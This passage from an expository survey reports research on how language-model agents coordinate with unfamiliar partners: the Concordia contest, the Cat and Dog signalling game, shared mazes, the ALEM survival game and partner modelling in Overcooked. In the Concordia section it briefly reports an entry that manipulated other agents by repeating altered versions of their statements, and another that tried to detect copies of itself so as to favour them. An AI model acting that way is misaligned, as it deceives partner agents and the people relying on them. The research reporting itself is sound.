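The Concordia contest, held in 2024, used a similar design for language-model agents but aimed more directly at mutual gains. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report the results. Agents talked and acted in text, and another language model decided what happened. There were five kinds of situation:

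- friends who prefer different pubs have to agree on one;
- merchants haggle over fruit;
- workers decide whether to strike, which helps only if enough of them do;
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders;
- contestants on a reality show play games such as the stag hunt.

Each agent played in two modes. As a *resident*, it and its copies formed the majority, and a few strangers joined them. As a *visitor*, it was in the minority and had to recognise how the others behaved. Most strangers offered real opportunities to cooperate, but some in the final tests did not.

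The 25 competing teams all had to write code around the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Their agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest, and only five did clearly better than the organisers' simple baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

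The five best agents and the baseline then played each other, and the ranking changed considerably. The previous leader, which chose a personality to counter its opponents, came last under the contest's main rating system. Three other scoring methods put it fourth of six, so how badly it did is uncertain. The winner, which had been fourth before the final, had been told by its designers to look for common ground without neglecting its own profit. An agent designed to avoid losses came third, but another entry with loss aversion in its name had finished 18th in the earlier round.

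Some entries would have been difficult partners. One, called "peace_agent", tried to manipulate others by repeating altered versions of their statements. Another tried to detect copies of itself so it could cooperate with them.

The low scores don't show that language models can't cooperate with strangers. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and its output was sometimes irrelevant to the game. Several teams also reported much higher scores during development than in the 14 final scenarios, which suggests they had adapted their agents too closely to the practice games. An average over all scenarios also doesn't distinguish agents that trusted too easily from those that trusted too little.

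### The price of caution

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), argues that making each agent faithfully serve its own user will not prevent conflict, because users want different things. For example, an assistant could serve its user well by reserving a table at every restaurant in town so that the user can decide later, but other people could not book the tables it was holding.

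Hammond and colleagues distinguish this kind of conflict from *miscoordination*, which is what happened to the two robots in the corridor. They demonstrate miscoordination with two language models, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian rules. When an emergency vehicle approached, one model pulled to the right and the other to the left, and they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Models without this training failed in two. More capable agents will probably get better at solving such problems, but they could also make conflicts worse, because they would be better at pursuing their own side's interests.

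Assuming the worst about strangers also carries risks. Hammond and colleagues list lack of trust as one, because agents that can't make credible promises or build a reputation miss out on mutual gains. They also point out that the guarantee an equilibrium policy gives in games like poker does not carry over to games with shared interests. In a stag hunt, for example, hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, but an agent that tries it gets nothing if its partner doesn't come.

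The features that protect a group from a saboteur may also make it less effective. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models worked on survival exercises in which they had to agree on a ranking. When one member had the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the others, the teams did almost as well as they did without a saboteur. The paper suggests that discussion dilutes any opinion far from the average. The same tendency kept teams from making good use of a member who knew the right answer.

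Two hunters who both insist on the safe option will earn 3 points a round for ever, instead of 4. Waiting for evidence doesn't help them. Suppose the partner either always hunts hares or is merely cautious, so that it hunts hares until the agent has tried for the stag once and joins every hunt after that. While the agent hunts hares, both types behave identically, so its belief stays where it began, just as it did with the imitator. To find out which type it has met, the agent must try for the stag once and get nothing. It can then hunt a hare in the next round while it sees whether the partner goes for the stag. With $n$ rounds left and a probability $q$ that the partner is the cautious type, this plan is worthwhile if

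$$3 + 4(n-2)q + 3(n-2)(1-q) > 3n, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{3}{n-2}.$$

The agent should try if $q$ is above $3/8$ with ten rounds left, or above $1/10$ with 32 rounds left. With five or fewer rounds left, this plan is never worth it. The threshold of $3/4$ is right for a single meeting but far too high when the two will meet many times.

An agent can also limit its losses to an imitator without having to recognise the imitator. After five successful stag hunts, it has 5 more points than it would have earned by hunting hares. If it never risks more than this lead, it can't end up worse off than an agent that only hunts hares. It could join a sixth hunt with ordinary payoffs, which risks 3 points, but not one with payoffs ten times as high, which risks 30. But if it is 90% sure that its partner will hunt the stag, it gives up 6 points on average by refusing the larger hunt.

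## Language-model agents from different developers

Most of the agents in the previous sections learned a single task through long training, so one trained on Overcooked can't play Hanabi. An agent built on a large language model can skip this training. It reads a description of the task and the payoffs, chooses an action, and can usually send its partner messages in ordinary language. Some programming tools already use models from several companies to write code together, so these agents do work with partners built by other developers.

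Instead of practice, these agents rely on what they learned from text. They have learned from many documents in which lists run alphabetically, a red arrow marks the thing to look at, and a light that comes on is a warning. Such associations could supply the focal points that the two robots in the corridor lacked. The same associations can also mislead, because one situation often fits several of them, and the partner may pick a different one.

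### A light that could mean cat or dog

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Adrian Hayler and colleagues test this with Cat and Dog, a small game from the work on off-belief learning. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. A wall separates her from Bob, who has to guess the animal. Alice can do one of the following:

- turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off, at no cost;
- remove the wall, which costs the pair 5 points and lets Bob see the animal;
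- end the game for 1 point.

If Alice hasn't ended the game, Bob either guesses or declines to guess. A correct guess scores 10 points, a wrong one −10, and declining half a point.

If both players know that "on" means cat, they earn 10 every time, and they would do just as well if both knew it meant dog. If two designers each choose one of these codes arbitrarily, their agents will match half the time and average $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 10 = 0$. Removing the wall earns $10 - 5 = 5$ for certain. More generally, if Alice thinks Bob will read the light as she does with probability $p$, signalling is worth $20p - 10$, which exceeds 5 only if $p > 3/4$. Strangers with no shared code have $p = 1/2$, so they should remove the wall.

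Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. A *text agent* reads the game so far and returns one action. A *code agent* writes a program with a policy for both players, and the researchers can then pair Alice from one program with Bob from another. The prompts explained that the agents would play with independently built partners. These are the average scores of the code agents:

| Model that wrote the program | Both players from one program | Players from two programs by the same model | Players from programs by different models |
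|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Programs by different models did about as well as if each had picked its code by tossing a coin. The values in the third column are rough because each comes from only three pairs of programs. Still, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro clearly tended to write the same code each time, though this did not help with a partner from another company.

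The models' codes usually had a rationale. Many put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which made "off" mean cat. Even alphabetical order depends on the language, since in German dog (*Hund*) comes before cat (*Katze*).

Text agents made similar mistakes. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. It turned on the light anyway to signal the cat, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light as a natural warning of a dog and guessed dog. It never considered declining to guess, which earns half a point, more than a random guess earns on average.

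The text agents Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so their signals carried no information. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 even with a copy of itself, while GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, acted as strangers should by removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess from a light as Bob.

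The agents played differently when the wording changed, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often and the two small models less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end it for 1 point. Telling the agents that their partner was an identical copy had a larger effect. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of games to about 5%. But it now turned on the light for both animals, so it had no single idea of the natural code that it could rely on a copy to share.

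Newer models and longer reasoning have had mixed effects. With GPT-5 mini, the average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because the model more often talked itself into believing that a shared code existed. Larger models removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, though by very different amounts:

| Share of games in which Alice removes the wall | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
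|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a later and more capable model than GPT-5.2, yet it made the safe choice far less often.

Associations learned from text can also help agents coordinate. In another game, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal with A or C, or choose B for a safe 8 points. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10, because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. Other-play ignores the meaning of labels, so it would choose the safe 8 points. Coordination becomes harder when two sensible associations favor different choices. In a game with levers, one lever paid 1.01 and another was labeled "big red arrow". Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

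### Agreeing on principles instead of signals

Developers can't agree on a code for every situation in advance, but they might agree on how their agents should treat codes in general. Hayler and colleagues propose a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text of general principles that every developer would add to its agents' prompts. It serves the same purpose as a common training rule in zero-shot coordination. Under their handwritten version, an agent must reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The two tests are whether an equivalent code could replace the one in use and whether the two players could swap roles.

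The principles worked very well in Cat and Dog. Text agents built on Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played five games in each of the 16 possible combinations. Without the principles, the combinations' average scores ranged from −1 to 7. With them, every combination scored exactly 5. For programs written by different models, the principles raised the average from −0.51 to 4.46. Showing the agents examples of good coordination from other games was less reliable.

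An agent in Alice's position gains from the principles even if Bob's developer ignores them, since anyone can name an animal they can see. Bob gains much less, because if Alice sends an arbitrary signal, the principles only let him take half a point instead of a gamble that averages zero. A company could therefore get part of the benefit by adopting the text even if no other company does, unlike with a convention such as keeping right.

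The principles can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, Alice can risk a signal in the first round, and Bob can correct his reading if he guesses wrong. The pair then scores 10 in each of the nine remaining rounds, or 90 on average over the whole game. Without the principles, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents scored 95.80 and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents scored 82.71. With them, both scored 50, the reward for revealing the answer every time. The principles also discouraged agents from using the code in which A means 1 and C means 2, and the cross-play average in the game with that code fell from 9.53 to 7.10, which is less than the reward for the safe option.

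In one game, two agents have to cross a fragile bridge. It collapses if they stay on it together for too long, with a penalty of 1,000 points, so one has to go first. Without the principles, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents made the bridge collapse in about one game in seven. With the principles, the collapses stopped and the average score rose from −149.69 to −15.86. But each agent now tended to wait for the other, and in 30% of games they took 20 steps or more to cross.

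Hayler and colleagues consider excess caution the better of the two failures. That seems right for a single meeting where a mistake would have serious consequences, but wrong for partners who will work together for a long time, as with the two hunters who never try for the stag. Another language model found a second version of the text by automated search. This version calls for actions that remain reasonable under several plausible readings by the partner. It is about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten version and helped Grok 4.1 Fast more. Neither version improved the scores of text agents in a small form of Hanabi.

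### Copies that think alike

A company whose agents mostly interact with each other might expect fewer problems, since copies of one model should reason alike. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* using single-round games without messages. They told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model. They scored the worst Nash equilibrium that treats the players alike as 0, the best joint result as 1 and the worst joint result as −1.

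Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint result in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. The other models were open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters. Many of them did well when the players had to choose the same thing and badly when they had to choose different things. For example, two copies that both decide to take the first option will succeed in the first kind of game and fail in the second. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in the second kind, much worse than choosing at random.

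GPT-5.6 Luna was among the models that did well when the two players had to choose differently. Copies that reason in the same way from the same information can't beat random choice at this, so the model must have used some difference between the players' situations, most likely that one copy was Player 1 and the other Player 2. Robots on a road may not have such numbers. Hayler and colleagues mention a 2024 video in which two Waymo cars meet at a narrow passage and each tries to give way to the other.

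Sinishaw and colleagues also tested teams, with four to six agents in each game. Scores were much lower than with two players, and when each agent had three options, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. These tests left out Gemini and GPT because of the cost, so they show only how smaller models behave in groups.

### Half a maze each

Agents that can talk coordinate more easily, since Alice could just say "cat", but they still need to agree on what their words mean. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Collaboration Gap* with 32 language models and a maze of 6 by 6 squares. Two agents each receive a map with about half of the squares hidden, and together the maps show the whole maze. The agents must agree on each move before making it, but can otherwise organize the conversation as they like, for up to 50 turns. Another model, GPT-4.1, extracts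 the route from the transcript.

The score measures what fraction of the way to the goal the agents got. If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the agents end up $b$ steps from the goal, they score $(a-b)/a$, so 1 means they arrived and 0 means they made no progress.

Each model first solved mazes alone, with 100 attempts per condition. With a complete map, about half of the models solved nearly every maze. About a third of the models scored significantly lower when a single agent was given both half-maps instead, so combining the maps is sometimes difficult in itself. Each model then worked with a copy of itself, with one half-map each, and almost every model did worse than it had alone. Davidson and colleagues call this drop the *collaboration gap*. It was especially large for small models distilled from bigger ones, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. However, the smaller Grok-3-mini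 did better than Grok-3.

One pair of Grok-3 agents failed because one gave positions as row then column, without saying so, and the other read them as column then row. They didn't notice because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. But (1,2) and (2,1) are different squares, so the agents were soon combining two maps that didn't match. This is another case of the corridor problem, except that one sentence stating the coordinate order at the start would have solved it.

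OpenAI's reasoning model o3 typically began by setting out a coordinate system, saying where the start was, and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1-mini could also solve mazes alone, but its first message explained the symbols on the map and little else. Together they scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When GPT-4.1-mini opened the conversation, o3 copied its style and planned one step at a time instead of working out the whole map first. Designers of ad hoc teammates usually want them to adapt to their partners, but here adapting led o3 to adopt a worse way of working.

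The researchers turned this into a method called *relay inference*, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a weaker one takes over. A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The message couldn't have contained the solution, since o3 had seen only half of the map. The longer two weak agents had already been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3. For a company that wants to save money, it therefore makes more sense to pay for a strong model to write the first message than to bring it in later.

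Most pairs of models from different developers scored no higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself, and some scored lower than either model did with its own copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini, for example, each did better with a copy than with the other. Grok-3-mini was unusually good with weaker partners. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move, Grok-3-mini compared the two maps again instead of accepting the rejection, and Gemini then identified its mistake. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how large the gap is with current models.

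### Long descriptions instead of private shorthand

People who talk repeatedly about the same things develop a shorthand. In a standard experiment, one person describes abstract shapes so that another can pick them out. A shape first described as "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" soon becomes "the dinosaur". Psychologists call this a *conceptual pact*, a temporary agreement between two particular speakers about what to call something.

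*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 human pairs with 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents in this game. The agents succeeded in 95% of their rounds and the people in nearly 100%, but the agents used about 129 words per round, compared with about 21 for the people. People's descriptions got shorter as the game went on, while the agents' stayed long.

The two agents in a pair used very similar words, but for GPT-5 this overlap came from the model's general habits rather than from any agreement between the agents. To test this, the researchers built artificial pairs by combining rounds from two different conversations about the same shape at about the same stage. If partners develop their own labels, their wording should overlap less in the artificial pairs than in the real ones. The overlap fell for people but stayed practically the same for GPT-5.

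A full description is useful among strangers because it works for a partner who has no history with the speaker, much as a level 1 off-belief agent in Hanabi relies on the literal meaning of a hint. It takes more words, but the game didn't penalise long messages, so the agents had no reason to be brief. Wang and colleagues paired GPT-5 only with itself, so the experiment doesn't establish how well such descriptions work with another developer's model, which might not see a dinosaur where GPT-5 does.

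### Planning together for longer

The maze and the shapes each take a short conversation. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much longer test, ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same object in the same step. In others, one agent has only a few steps to finish what another has started. The game sets these requirements afresh each time, so agents can't memorise them.

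ALEM scores ordinary progress and coordination separately, each as a percentage of the maximum reward. These are results from the hardest of three settings, where each language-model team consisted of three copies:

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Average of all 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 |
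| Agents trained for 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Three people | 24.4 | 18.9 |

Without practice, Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as well as agents that had practised for a billion steps. GPT-5.4 was nearly as good as Gemini at ordinary tasks but scored only a quarter as much on coordination. It traded objects with its teammates more than any other model did, so it wasn't ignoring them. Three of the researchers played one session as the human team, using only 455 of the 10,000 available steps. Their score suggests, though only roughly, that much better results are possible.

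Talking mattered more for coordination than anything else the researchers tested. Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 and Gemma's from 8.8 to 3.8, while their scores on ordinary tasks changed little. Gemini's messages dealt with timing more often than Gemma's (36% against 22%), which helps when two agents must strike the same rock in the same step. Good instructions also mattered, as Gemma scored only 0.7 on coordination when the prompt explained the ordinary rules but left out the rules and cues for joint tasks.

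Tessera and colleagues then built six mixed teams, three combining models from different developers and three using only Google's models. They compared each team's score with its three members' average score in teams of copies. All six coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although five did slightly better on ordinary tasks. Scores also varied with the roles the models took. One team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0 on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 with Gemini as the miner, compared with an average of 11.9 for its members in teams of copies. Six teams are too few to show which combinations work, but none gained from a strong member as the weaker models had from o3's first message.

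### Knowing what a partner is doing, and acting on it

A language model can correctly infer what its partner is doing and still continue with a plan that no longer fits. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) measures this in a version of Overcooked with more jobs, such as washing, chopping and plating. A language model chooses the agent's next job, and a conventional program carries it out over many steps. The paper's measure, the *belief–action gap*, is the share of decisions in which the agent is right about its partner's current job but picks or continues a job that doesn't complement it.

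BayesBeliefAgent uses Bayes' rule to infer its partner's current job from the partner's movements, with a list of jobs in place of types. If the partner's actions are very unlikely under an estimate that was confident and stable, the agent stops its current job and prompts the language model for a new one. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that its partner is washing, and the partner walks to the chopping board. The agent checks whether this movement is surprising before it updates its belief, because after the update chopping would explain it.

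With GPT-4o as the planner, BayesBeliefAgent correctly identified its partner's job 79% of the time in an open kitchen, about the same as the 78% for ProAgent, an earlier language-model planner without the alarm. But the belief–action gap was 20% for BayesBeliefAgent and 41% for ProAgent. With partners who preferred plating and washing, BayesBeliefAgent scored 1,533 and ProAgent 732. Other rules for when to replan, such as every ten steps or whenever another language model recommended it, scored nearly as high in this kitchen but called the planner 43 to 169 times per game, compared with twice for BayesBeliefAgent.

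The newer GPT-5.2 didn't do consistently better than GPT-4o in the same role. In seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, at least one of GAMMA and TALENTS, two learned agents made for unfamiliar partners, outscored both versions. Both versions scored almost nothing in a kitchen that forces the cooks to pass things to each other. Goel and colleagues also wrote the list of jobs by hand, so the program would force a partner doing something else into one of the listed categories, as Uber's software did with the woman in Tempe. The program also judges the partner's movements by how the agent itself would do each job, and a partner from another developer may do the same job differently.

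### Should agents share a fixed protocol?

Developers can avoid some of these misunderstandings by agreeing beforehand on how agents exchange messages. If a protocol had required agents to give the row first in every position, the two Grok-3 agents would have read each other's maps correctly. Fixed formats also let ordinary software reject messages with missing fields. Most current multi-agent systems rely on a protocol or on a central program that directs the agents. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024, mainly to connect models to tools and data. Google published Agent2Agent, which covers messages between agents, in 2025.

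Davidson and colleagues object that nobody can define in advance a message for every situation agents will meet, or force agents that belong to many different parties to use the protocol. They point out that earlier attempts ran into similar limits. In the 1990s, researchers designed general languages for software agents, such as KQML and later the FIPA standard. In a 1998 review of the field, Munindar Singh wrote that agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, could not communicate with each other.

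Despite both objections, protocols are still useful where they fit. Many tasks involve coordinates, times and prices, and a standard way to write them takes little effort. But the objections do mean that agents also need to handle cases the standard doesn't cover. The first message from o3 suggests one way to do this. It amounts to a small protocol for a single maze, which the partner can accept or question before either agent moves. This works only if the partner follows the protocol and if one of the agents notices that they need an agreement, which the Grok-3 agents did not.

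A shared format also doesn't ensure that messages are true. The FIPA standard based the meaning of messages on the assumption that agents are cooperative and truthful. The Concordia contest entry that altered other agents' statements when repeating them could have sent every altered version in a valid format.
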